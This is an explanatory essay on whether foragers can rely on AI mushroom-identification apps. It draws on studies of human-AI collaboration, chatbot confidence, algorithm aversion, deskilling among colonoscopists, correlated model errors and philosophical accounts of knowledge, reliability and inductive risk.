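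On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Hedges' *g* expresses the size of these differences as the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large effect, and 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone, a small effect. This second gap was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, such as edible or poisonous.

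Much depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
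| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The experiments suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. A novice forager probably resembles the participants who judged hotel reviews, and an expert those who identified birds. The contrast between those two groups is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in other ways. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a weak guide to any particular app.

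A simple calculation shows why knowing when to overrule matters more than the overall amount of trust. Suppose an app judges 100 mushrooms edible or poisonous and is right about 70. Two foragers each follow its advice 70 times, and do the opposite the other 30 times:

| | Forager A | Forager B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 49 of 70 | 65 of 70 |
| Follows wrong advice | 21 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
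| Correct decisions | 58 | 90 |

Forager A overrules right and wrong advice equally often and does worse than the app alone. Forager B mostly overrules wrong advice and does much better. More generally, if the app is right with probability *a*, and the forager overrules a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *r* of its right ones, then

share of correct decisions = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

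This exceeds *a* only if *w*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The forager must be more than 2.3 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one if the app is right 70% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95% of the time. A more accurate app is therefore harder to improve on, and a user whose corrections helped with an old app may reduce accuracy when overruling a newer, better one.

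Accuracy alone is a poor measure for foragers, however, because overruling a warning and overruling an "edible" verdict have very different consequences. In the earlier example, the app called 24 of 200 deadly mushrooms edible and warned about the other 176. A user who rejected half of those 24 "edible" verdicts but also ignored one in ten of the correct warnings would accept about 30 deadly mushrooms, more than the 24 they would accept by always following the app. A user who overruled only "edible" verdicts would accept 12, because rejecting a mushroom can lose them a meal but can't poison them.

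### Long and confident answers

Chatbots usually answer in fluent sentences, which may affect how much people trust them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States and three older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each participant read the models' answers to 40 questions on academic subjects or trivia and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

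People who saw the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers deliberately included questions across a wide range of difficulty, and the models answered only about half the multiple-choice questions correctly, so some participants may have overestimated the models because they expected easier questions.

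The participants were also bad at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, and a harder set of questions doesn't explain this as easily. Their estimates had an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' mistakes that the models' explanations did not convey.

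A second set of experiments varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was right. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a short statement of certainty, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People gave the lowest confidence ratings to answers with the "not sure" wording.

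Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. This made people's estimates more accurate and helped them recognise likely mistakes, but their own answers to the questions didn't improve, probably because recognising a doubtful answer doesn't reveal the right one. An older experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), similarly found that showing a confidence score for each case could help people adjust their trust, but whether this improved their decisions might depend on their having knowledge that the AI lacked.

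Foragers are in a better position than these participants because they don't have to supply the right name. Someone who learns that "field mushroom" is a doubtful answer can leave the mushroom alone. Wording that accurately conveys the model's uncertainty could therefore prevent poisonings even if it never helped anyone identify a species. It would not help when the model's internal confidence in a wrong name is high.

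Participants usually accepted the models' answers, choosing them 82% of the time in the multiple-choice experiments. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions, so overruling the model without relevant knowledge slightly lowered their accuracy.

### After a visible mistake

Other experiments found that people trust algorithms too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) describe five studies with 2,367 participants in all. Some participants predicted how successful business students had been, using information from the students' applications. Others predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before the final round, participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or those of a human, usually themselves.

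The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. Human forecasts of student success had 15% to 29% more error than the model's, and human forecasts about airline passengers had almost twice as much error as the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts and the correct results were less likely to choose the model than those who had not. This was true even of most groups that had seen the model beat the human.

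In the first study, participants rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 if they had seen no forecasts and 2.49 if they had seen the model's forecasts. Their confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after practice, which was not a statistically significant difference. Seeing the model's mistakes seems to have reduced people's confidence in it more than seeing their own larger mistakes reduced their confidence in themselves.

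*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the opposite preference in six experiments, with laypeople following advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This conflicts only partly with the findings of Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants in their first study also had more confidence in the model than in themselves before they saw any results. Many people may start out favouring an algorithm and lose confidence when they see it make mistakes.

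Foragers rarely see the mistakes that matter most. If an app identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible, a user who throws the mushroom away never learns of the error, and one who eats a death cap learns too late. More obvious mistakes, such as labelling a mushroom an apple, might put off some users. The remaining users would then tend to be people who haven't noticed the app fail, and they might trust it too much.

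Distrust of algorithms and over-reliance on them can also occur within the same profession. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a review of AI tools for examining the gut, warns that some doctors may distrust a tool after seeing mistakes or too many alerts, while others may defer to it even when their own judgement is better.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting people do this is useful when the algorithm is better than its users, but it could be dangerous in a mushroom app if users changed "death cap" to the edible species they had hoped for. The app could limit this danger by letting users change its verdict only to a more cautious one.

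A general reminder to be sceptical may not be enough to stop people relying too heavily on an AI. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau ran two image-classification experiments in which the AI's advice got worse partway through. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they did this work, urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it. One possible reason is that a general reminder also makes people reject correct answers. But a forager who rejects a correct "edible" verdict loses only a meal, so scepticism could make eating safer even if it lowers overall accuracy.

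### How trust can grow in the wrong places

Foragers usually test an app on mushrooms they already know. These tend to be common, distinctive species, which are often easy for the app too. The chatbots in Quesma's first test, for example, recognised most parasol mushrooms but often misidentified deadly fool's funnels as edible species. Testing a chatbot on parasols would give a forager very little evidence about how well it identifies fool's funnels.

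Other signs of quality can mislead in the same way. Some participants in *EUCA* said they would trust an AI system more if it were trained on a larger dataset. A mushroom app could advertise a million training photographs and still have very few of some deadly species. A high overall accuracy figure can also hide poor performance on those species.

The mushroom experiments can't show how quickly trust carries over from easy species to hard ones. Players at the festival saw their results only at the end, so they couldn't build trust through a run of confirmed successes. A better test would give people feedback on distinctive mushrooms, then show them wrong advice about dangerous look-alikes. If earlier success encouraged overreliance, people who got feedback would follow the wrong advice more often than those who didn't.

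Hope can also affect how carefully someone checks an answer. A person who has carried a basket of mushrooms home may look for reasons to doubt "death cap" but accept "field mushroom" at once. Suppose a careful check would catch 90% of an app's mistakes, and the forager checks every "poisonous" verdict but only one "edible" verdict in five. The checks would then catch only 18% of the poisonous mushrooms labelled edible, and most of the effort would go into finding edible mushrooms labelled poisonous. It would be safer to check every "edible" verdict and fewer of the "poisonous" ones.

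The poisonings in Wuhan and Nara fit this pattern, but such reports can't show how common it is. Neither can the Linz experiments, because the players had no real meal to look forward to.

The lack of knowledge that leads people to ask an app also makes it hard for them to notice when the answer is wrong, even if they try to check every answer. For example, a forager who has never heard of the sac at the base of a death cap will think a photograph is complete even if it leaves out the base.

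### Loss of skill

Regular use of an app could also leave people less able to identify mushrooms without it. There seem to be no experiments on this with foragers, but doctors who perform colonoscopies provide some evidence. They guide a camera through the bowel, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Finding and removing adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, helps prevent bowel cancer.

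A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

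The result may reflect a loss of skill or attention, but the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients, the season or other changes at the centres could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers' conclusion that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in colonoscopies done without it.

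A newer Norwegian study found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies: before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
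|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but they kept little or none of this improvement once they stopped using it. Their overall rate was higher after AI than before it, largely because the doctors who had found more polyps from the start performed a larger share of the procedures in the last phase. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 1.03 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). This estimate doesn't account for changes in the patients, more of whom had symptoms in the last phase. It is also imprecise because three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in that phase.

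The two studies may be compatible. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding ratio for finding a polyp was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A modest decline, to about 0.8 times the original odds, would fit both. The studies also measured different growths, and the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI, whereas the Polish centres had introduced it into routine work.

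Neither result transfers directly to mushrooms. The doctors had each already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, and they kept examining patients themselves while the AI was running. An experienced forager who still digs up and checks each mushroom may lose little skill by using an app. A beginner who only photographs caps may never develop that skill. The Norwegian results give some reason for concern, because the less experienced doctors improved while the AI was on but showed no clear benefit once it was off.

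## Whether an app's answer can give knowledge that a mushroom is safe

When an app correctly identifies a field mushroom, its user gains a true belief, but not necessarily knowledge. For example, someone who correctly guesses the winner of a horse race doesn't know which horse will win. Philosophers disagree about what else a true belief needs to count as knowledge. On most of their accounts, though, a person who has only one photograph and one name from a current app doesn't know that the mushroom is safe, even when the app is right. Acting without knowledge can still be sensible if the odds are good enough.

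### The painted mule

Dretske (1970), in *Epistemic Operators*, describes a father who shows his son the zebras at a zoo. The animals look like zebras and the sign on the pen says "Zebras", so most people would say that he knows what they are. But cleverly painted mules would look the same, and the father hasn't checked for paint or asked the staff. Dretske concludes that the father doesn't know that the animals aren't painted mules, because his evidence fits painted mules as well as it fits zebras.

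A photograph taken from above has the same weakness if a death cap and a field mushroom look alike from that angle. Suppose that of 100 finds, 40 are field mushrooms, 10 are death caps that look the same from above, and 50 are other mushrooms that look different. The photograph rules out the 50, which raises the chance of a field mushroom from 40% to 80% and the chance of a death cap from 10% to 20%. So the photograph is good evidence that the find is an edible field mushroom, even though it also doubles the chance of a death cap. The ratio of field mushrooms to death caps remains four to one, because the photograph can't distinguish between them.

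Dretske then claims, more surprisingly, that the father does know that the animals are zebras. A zebra can't be a mule, so it seems that anyone who knows they are zebras must also know they aren't mules. This inference relies on closure, the principle that if you know one thing, and know that another follows from it, you know the other as well. Dretske rejects closure, comparing knowing with explaining. If Brenda skipped dessert because she was full, that explains why she didn't order one and eat it, but not why she didn't order one and throw it at the waiter, although both follow from her skipping dessert. An explanation covers only the relevant alternatives, and he thinks the same is true of knowledge. To know something, one has to rule out only the alternatives that might have come about in the circumstances if the actual state of affairs had not.

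This lenient standard doesn't help most foragers. A zoo without zebras would hardly have painted a mule to look like one, so the father can ignore that possibility. But where death caps grow, if the white mushroom in the grass had not been a field mushroom, it might well have been a death cap. The death cap is then a relevant alternative, and the photograph taken from above doesn't rule it out.

Vogel's *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* defends closure by arguing that the father does know that the animals aren't painted mules, because he knows that zoos generally show real animals and that disguising a mule would be a lot of trouble. To show how much this background information matters, Vogel imagines a driver in ranch country who stops beside the road and sees a striped animal in a pen. It looks just as much like a zebra as the one at the zoo, but it is far from clear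 that the driver knows it is one. Stine (1976) reaches a similar verdict about the father for a different reason. In an honest zoo, the painted mule is not a relevant hypothesis, so he doesn't need evidence against it.

The forager is closer to the driver than to the father. A forager's background information is mainly the base rate, and a photo taken from above can be very informative to someone who knows that no death caps grow nearby. An app's label doesn't replace that information. The sign on the zebra pen is evidence beyond how the animals look, because the people who put the zebras there also put up the sign. The app, however, bases its label on the mushroom's appearance, which the death cap shares.

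### When a look-alike is relevant

*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) shows that an alternative can become relevant without the person noticing. Henry is driving through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and he would have called any of them a barn too. Most people who hear about the fronts no longer say he knows it is a barn. Goldman's explanation is that a person knows something is true only if they can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant situation in which it is false.

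Henry's case is like that of a forager who picks a real field mushroom in a park that also has destroying angels. The app correctly labels it a field mushroom. If it would have given a destroying angel the same label, the forager doesn't know what they have picked. Accuracy tests still count this answer as a success, so some of an app's correct answers give the user no knowledge.

The Californian patients who had learned to forage in other countries may be a real example. The places where they learned may have had no deadly species that looked like the one they wanted, so they may have known what they were eating there. In California the same skill, used just as carefully, no longer gave them knowledge, because the local mushrooms were different.

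It is hard to say how common a look-alike must be before it is relevant. Goldman asks whether fake barns would matter to Henry if they existed only in Sweden, and leaves the question open. He considers one view on which a person's circumstances determine which alternatives are relevant, and another on which the word "know" is not so precise and much depends on what the speaker has in mind. He prefers the second but stays officially neutral. He also suggests that people are more likely to treat an alternative as relevant when it is more probable or closer to the actual situation.

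Neither of these factors accounts for how bad the alternative would be. Even if only one find in 10,000 is a destroying angel, anyone about to eat the mushroom would want to rule that out.

### Reliable over which mushrooms?

Other philosophers look at how the belief came about. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed what is now called reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Such processes include good eyesight and memory, but not guesswork or wishful thinking. The process doesn't have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or be able to explain why.

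Goldman's account seems promising for app users, who mostly can't explain how their app works. But he counts only what happens inside the believer's head as part of the process, which excludes the app. The user reads a name on the screen and concludes that the mushroom belongs to that species. Goldman requires that a step like this, which starts from another belief, generally lead to true conclusions when the starting belief is true. People seldom misread a name, so whether the step meets this requirement depends almost entirely on how often the displayed name is correct.

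It then matters a great deal how one describes the process. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, use an example about trees. Smith looks out of a window and recognises a maple. She has used her eyes, judged a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, which in this case was glass. All of these descriptions are accurate, but the kinds of process they pick out are not equally reliable. Reliabilism can't say whether her belief is justified until it says which description counts. The same thing happens with an imaginary app that calls a white-gilled mushroom edible:

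| Description of the process | "Edible" verdicts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing the app about any mushroom | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |
| Believing it about a white-gilled mushroom | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Believing it about a white-gilled mushroom under an oak, photographed from above | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Believing it about this mushroom, today | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four rows describe the same act by the user. The belief looks justified under the description in the top row and unjustified under the one in the third. The last row is useless because a process that happens only once is always either completely reliable or completely unreliable, as Goldman himself pointed out.

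He suggested that the relevant processes should work on beliefs about any subject. This would exclude a rule such as "believe whatever the Pope asserts", and presumably also "believe whatever this app displays". That leaves something like "believe a source that seems competent", which puts the best and worst apps in the same class.

Conee and Feldman consider several other proposals and conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". Grouping together all judgements of species fails because ordinary people easily recognise a giraffe but confuse crocodiles with alligators. Grouping by habit or routine fails because a person often uses several at once. They also require a solution to follow a general rule, rather than choose the description case by case to get the verdict that already seems right.

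The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which is a method's record over all or many of its uses, from local reliability, which is its record in situations close to the one at hand. An app's advertised accuracy measures its global reliability, but a forager needs to know its local reliability.

For the practical decision, a fairly good rule is to use the narrowest class for which the error rate is known. A forager who can see white gills should therefore go by the 80% for white-gilled mushrooms, not the overall 99%. If nobody has measured the rate for such mushrooms, the overall figure tells the forager little. This rule doesn't rescue reliabilism as a theory, because it bases the choice of class on the forager's evidence. Conee and Feldman would probably object that the quality of the evidence, not reliability, then explains whether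 the belief is justified. They already reject a version of reliabilism that sorts beliefs by whether they are based on adequate evidence.

### The lottery problem

Even if an app's error rate is known and very low, its answer may not be enough for someone to know that a mushroom is safe. Someone who holds one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery can be almost certain that it will lose, but most epistemologists deny that the holder knows this before the draw.

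Vogel extends the problem to everyday beliefs with the example of a parked car. You left it on a side street a few hours ago, and you would normally say you know where it is. But thieves steal hundreds of cars in American cities every day, and many people would say you don't know that yours is not one of them. Vogel identifies three features that make this case like a lottery. A theft would be unlikely but not abnormal. The crime figures give you a small reason to think your car is gone. And it would be arbitrary to believe your car is safe while accepting that someone else's, parked just like yours, is not.

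An "edible" verdict from the earlier imaginary app, with its 1 in 370 chance of being wrong, has all three features. It would not be strange for one of 370 such mushrooms to be deadly. The error rate is a statistical reason to worry about this one, and the forager has nothing to distinguish this verdict from the other 369. On this account, the forager is in the same position as someone holding a lottery ticket, except that the unlikely outcome is being poisoned.

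A dark spore print also leaves some chance of error. But if a death cap seemed to give a dark print, something would have gone wrong, such as a mix-up of two caps, and the forager could look for the cause. An app, however, can confuse two species that look the same without malfunctioning. This may explain why a careful forager with a print seems to know something that the app's user doesn't.

The argument against knowledge also applies to many everyday beliefs, however. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge and Lotteries* explains, a person who can't know that their lottery ticket will lose apparently can't know that they won't be able to afford an overseas holiday this year. By the same reasoning, nobody could know what they will be doing tomorrow, because some people die of unexpected heart attacks. *Lotteries, knowledge, and inconsistent belief* defends the minority view that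 the holder does know that the ticket will lose.

Vogel suggests that people's judgements shift partly for psychological reasons. They tend to treat an improbable event as impossible until someone mentions it, and then to give it too much weight. A forager who has never thought of death caps may say "I know it's a field mushroom", then take it back after hearing about them, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

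Whichever account of lotteries is right, not knowing that a mushroom is safe is not in itself a reason to leave it uneaten. Suppose one punnet of shop mushrooms in ten million contained a death cap. A shopper couldn't know that their punnet was safe, but the risk would be less than a hundredth of the action threshold of about 1 in 75,000, and they could sensibly cook the mushrooms. The app fails because a risk of 1 in 370 is too high, and it would be too high even if the app's verdict counted as knowledge.

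### Does knowledge depend on what is at stake?

A forager might write "field mushroom" under a picture in a pub quiz but refuse to eat the same mushroom at home. The evidence is the same, but eating the wrong mushroom could be fatal, whereas a wrong quiz answer only loses a point.

Stanley (2005), in *Knowledge and Practical Interests*, holds that how much depends on being right can affect whether a person knows something. In his best-known example, a couple consider putting off a trip to the bank until Saturday. They remember that it was open on a recent Saturday. According to Stanley, they know it will be open if little depends on the trip, but not if an important payment depends on it, even though they have the same memory in both cases.

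In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Fantl and McGrath (2002) defend the related claim that two people can have the same evidence for something while only one of them is justified in believing it. They introduce the idea with a traveller in Boston who casually asks whether a train makes all the small stops. The answer hardly matters to the traveller, so a stranger's word is enough to justify believing it. It would not be enough for someone whose career depended on getting off at one of those stops. Fantl and McGrath also base their argument on a general condition, that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for them to choose as if it were true.

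Applied to the mushroom and extended to knowledge, the reasoning goes like this:

1. If the forager knows that this is a field mushroom, they can take that for granted when deciding what to do.
2. If they take it for granted, they should eat it.
3. With a 1 in 370 chance that it is deadly, they should not eat it.
4. So they don't know that it is a field mushroom.

Opponents usually reject the first step, that knowledge is the standard for reasoning about what to do. In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, Brown (2008) argues against the view that stakes affect knowledge, which relies on this idea. A familiar example is a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and looks at the notes again before removing a kidney. It is natural to say that she knows which kidney to remove and checks anyway because a mistake would be terrible. On the opponents'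 view, the forager may likewise know what the mushroom is both in the quiz and in the kitchen, and the danger changes only what they should do.

Both positions have awkward consequences. If stakes affect knowledge, the forager knows the mushroom is edible during the quiz, loses that knowledge when they plan to eat it, and may regain it after throwing the mushroom away. The opposing view implies that someone could truthfully say "I know this is edible, but I won't eat it because it might be poisonous", which sounds close to a contradiction. Appeals to ordinary usage haven't settled the matter, since surveys of ordinary speakers have cast doubt on Stanley's reading of his own cases.

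Some of these cases also have a simpler explanation. People who have a lot to lose often want more evidence before they make up their minds. The cook may believe only that the mushroom is probably a field mushroom. If so, the cook doesn't know that it is one, because knowing something requires believing it.

Brian Weatherson agrees that a person's interests affect knowledge, but he thinks the odds matter more than the size of the loss. In *Defending Interest Relative Invariantism*, a man follows his memory of where a shop is instead of checking the map on his phone. If he is right, he gains a few seconds of undistracted strolling. If he is wrong, he has to search several blocks, a loss easily 20 times the size of the gain. The chance that he is right is at most 95%, so he loses on average, because 0.95 × 1 is less than 0.05 × 20. Since it would be reasonable to rely on his memory if he knew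 where the shop was, Weatherson concludes that he doesn't know. Nothing important is at stake, but checking the map is easy. Digging up the base of a mushroom's stem is also easy, and it protects against a much larger loss. On this view, a person may lack knowledge even in the quiz. In *Interests*, a character called Anisa loses some of her knowledge merely by entering a game in which she wants to win as much money as possible.

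The quiz is a weaker test of these views than it appears, because a willingness to answer doesn't show that the forager knows. When a wrong answer does no harm, the best policy is to write down the most probable name, even if its probability is only 40%. A person who relied on one photograph from above couldn't tell the field mushroom from a death cap in the quiz either, so on Goldman's account they didn't know the answer there. The dispute over stakes matters more for someone with better evidence, such as a forager who has seen dark gills but hasn't taken a spore print. Both sides would still advise that forager not to eat the mushroom until the remaining risk was low enough.

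### Who should set the cut-off

An app usually gives the quiz player and the cook the same answer, so its maker has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the app shows a name or the word "edible". The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that nobody can make such a decision on the evidence alone. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough, and what counts as strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand stronger evidence before declaring that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before declaring that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

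Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses, instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decisions to others. He noted that people use the same hypothesis for many purposes, so the harm from being wrong about it varies. A batch of vaccine might be good enough for animals but not for children. On this view, an app should display "field mushroom, 97%" and let each user decide what to do.

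Rudner had anticipated this argument. He said that reporting a probability of 97% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, and the scientist must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey could answer that being 97% confident is not the same as accepting the claim that the probability is 97%. That answer works better for a person's private opinion than for a published number that other people will use.

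Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at what scientists do before they have a probability to report. In research on the chemical dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline slides, and counting too many tumours could lead to needless regulation, while counting too few could leave people exposed. Douglas later argued that values can help decide how much evidence is enough but must not serve as evidence, so convenience is no reason to report that a chemical is safe.

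Makers of mushroom classifiers face choices of the kind she describes. They have to decide whether to class the yellow knight as edible or poisonous, since countries disagree about it. They also decide whether to train on photographs with uncertain labels, and whether to penalise mistakes about deadly species more heavily during training. The organisers of FungiCLEF had to choose a penalty for calling a poisonous mushroom edible, and even setting equal penalties would have been a judgement about what matters.

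Jeffrey's division of labour also requires probabilities that the eater can use. Scores for rare deadly species are often badly calibrated, and the display can hide what information they contain. An app that rounds to whole percentages shows "100%" for anything above 99.5%, so a risk of 1 in 201 looks the same as a risk of 1 in 75,000. To show that a mushroom meets the threshold, the app would need to display an accurate figure of at least 99.9987%.

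The eater knows whether the mushroom is for dinner and who will eat it. The maker is more likely to know which species the network confuses, but can't see the user's purpose. Neither is therefore well placed to set one cut-off for every use. Since a species name has many harmless uses, it makes sense for the app to report its best estimate of the name, along with the alternatives and their probabilities, without adjusting the numbers towards caution. The word "edible" is different because it is specifically about eating. A maker who displays it has already judged what risk is acceptable for the eater, and should set the cut-off for someone who will take the word literally.

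### Relying on a process that nobody can inspect

Neither an app's user nor its maker can fully follow how it arrived at a name. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether its results are right. It is essentially opaque if that person, given human limits, couldn't know all of this. An engineer can print out every weight in a neural network, but no one can work through millions of them and see why they produce the answer "field mushroom".

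Much of what app users don't know is information that a company could publish, such as the list of species in the training data, the number of death cap photographs and the app's errors for each species. Publishing it wouldn't explain how the network works, but it would help a forager decide whether to rely on the app.

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing the results of a process they cannot see inside. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's theory to computers. The justification comes from evidence that the process usually gives correct results. They say this evidence can come from four sources: checks that the program works as designed and matches the world, tests of whether its results hold up when conditions vary, its history of successes and failures, and the expert knowledge that went into it.

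A mushroom app could in principle have all four kinds of support. Its maker could test it against DNA-labelled finds, photograph the same specimen in different light, keep a record of confirmed mistakes, and have mycologists check the labels. The evidence for current apps is patchy at best, and their record of mistakes is especially weak because users rarely learn which species they picked. Computational reliabilism also inherits the generality problem. A network that has passed every test on common species may be unreliable on white-gilled ones, so calling it reliable means little without specifying which mushrooms.

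People also rely on human experts who can't explain how they reach their judgements. Goldman describes Sam, who can tell the identical twins Judy and Trudy apart but may not know which cues he uses. If he regularly gets them right, he knows it is Judy when he sees her in the street. An experienced mycologist may likewise recognise a death cap at a glance without being able to say how. If the mycologist can have knowledge without being able to explain it, it is hard to see why a network would have to explain its verdict for that verdict to be sound.

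The comparison suggests that an opaque app could give knowledge, but it doesn't show that current apps do. Sam counts as knowing because he wouldn't mistake Trudy for Judy. An app that would give a death cap the same name as a field mushroom lacks this ability, and explaining how the app works wouldn't supply it. The mycologist can also dig up the mushroom when a glance isn't enough. Even if Sam knows, a stranger needs some reason to think he can tell the twins apart before taking his word, and a forager needs the same sort of reason before relying on an app. On Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even when the believer has no idea why, but someone who has no idea whether an app is reliable can't use its reliability in deciding whether to eat.

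### Trust and reliance

Many philosophers think that trust involves more than expecting something to work. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that we trust people when we depend on their goodwill towards us, so they can betray us, whereas things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. A climber whose rope breaks can blame the manufacturer but not the rope. In this sense nobody can trust an app, because it has no goodwill. Its users can rely on it, and they can trust or distrust the company that chose the cut-off and wrote the word "edible".

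C. Thi Nguyen uses the word "trust" more broadly in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022). On his account, to trust something is to stop asking whether it will hold, as a climber can with a rope and people do with the ground they walk on. He thinks we couldn't manage without this attitude, since nobody can check everything they depend on. People can certainly trust an app in this sense. A climber has good reason to stop questioning a rope that has passed a test at loads far above a falling person's weight, but no mushroom app has passed a comparable test. A forager who has stopped questioning the app's answer has no reason to dig up the stem and check it.

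## Second opinions, inspectors and rules for apps

A forager who doubts an app's answer can ask a second app, look in a field guide, take a spore print or show the mushroom to an expert. Each check adds safety only if it catches the app's mistakes. A second app can easily make the same mistake, but an expert who handles the whole mushroom is less likely to do so.

### How much a second app adds

Suppose two apps each call 10% of deadly mushrooms edible. If their errors are independent, both will make this error on 1% of deadly mushrooms. If they fail on exactly the same specimens, both will make it on 10%, and the second app adds nothing. Between these extremes,

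share that both call edible = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is each app's false-edible rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the apps' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation | Both apps say "edible" | At least one says "edible" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second app catches 45% of the deadly mushrooms that the first one called edible, instead of 90%. The last column gives the risk for someone who keeps asking until an app says "edible". A second app usually raises that risk. It helps only a forager who rejects the mushroom if either app says "poisonous".

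No one seems to have published figures on how often two mushroom apps call the same poisonous specimen edible. Quesma gave all its chatbots the same photographs, so someone could calculate such a figure from its results. Until someone does, the evidence has to come from other subjects.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both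 missed, so consulting two models with different brand names doesn't guarantee two independent opinions.

This measure doesn't quite fit the forager's problem, because two apps can give different names that are both dangerously wrong. If one identifies a death cap as a field mushroom and the other identifies it as a straw mushroom, both have named an edible species. The disagreement is still a useful warning if the forager notices it.

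A majority vote may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, though no doubt sometimes by luck. A forager could use the models' disagreements by discarding any mushroom that even one model classified as poisonous, but with 15 models this would probably mean discarding many edible ones.

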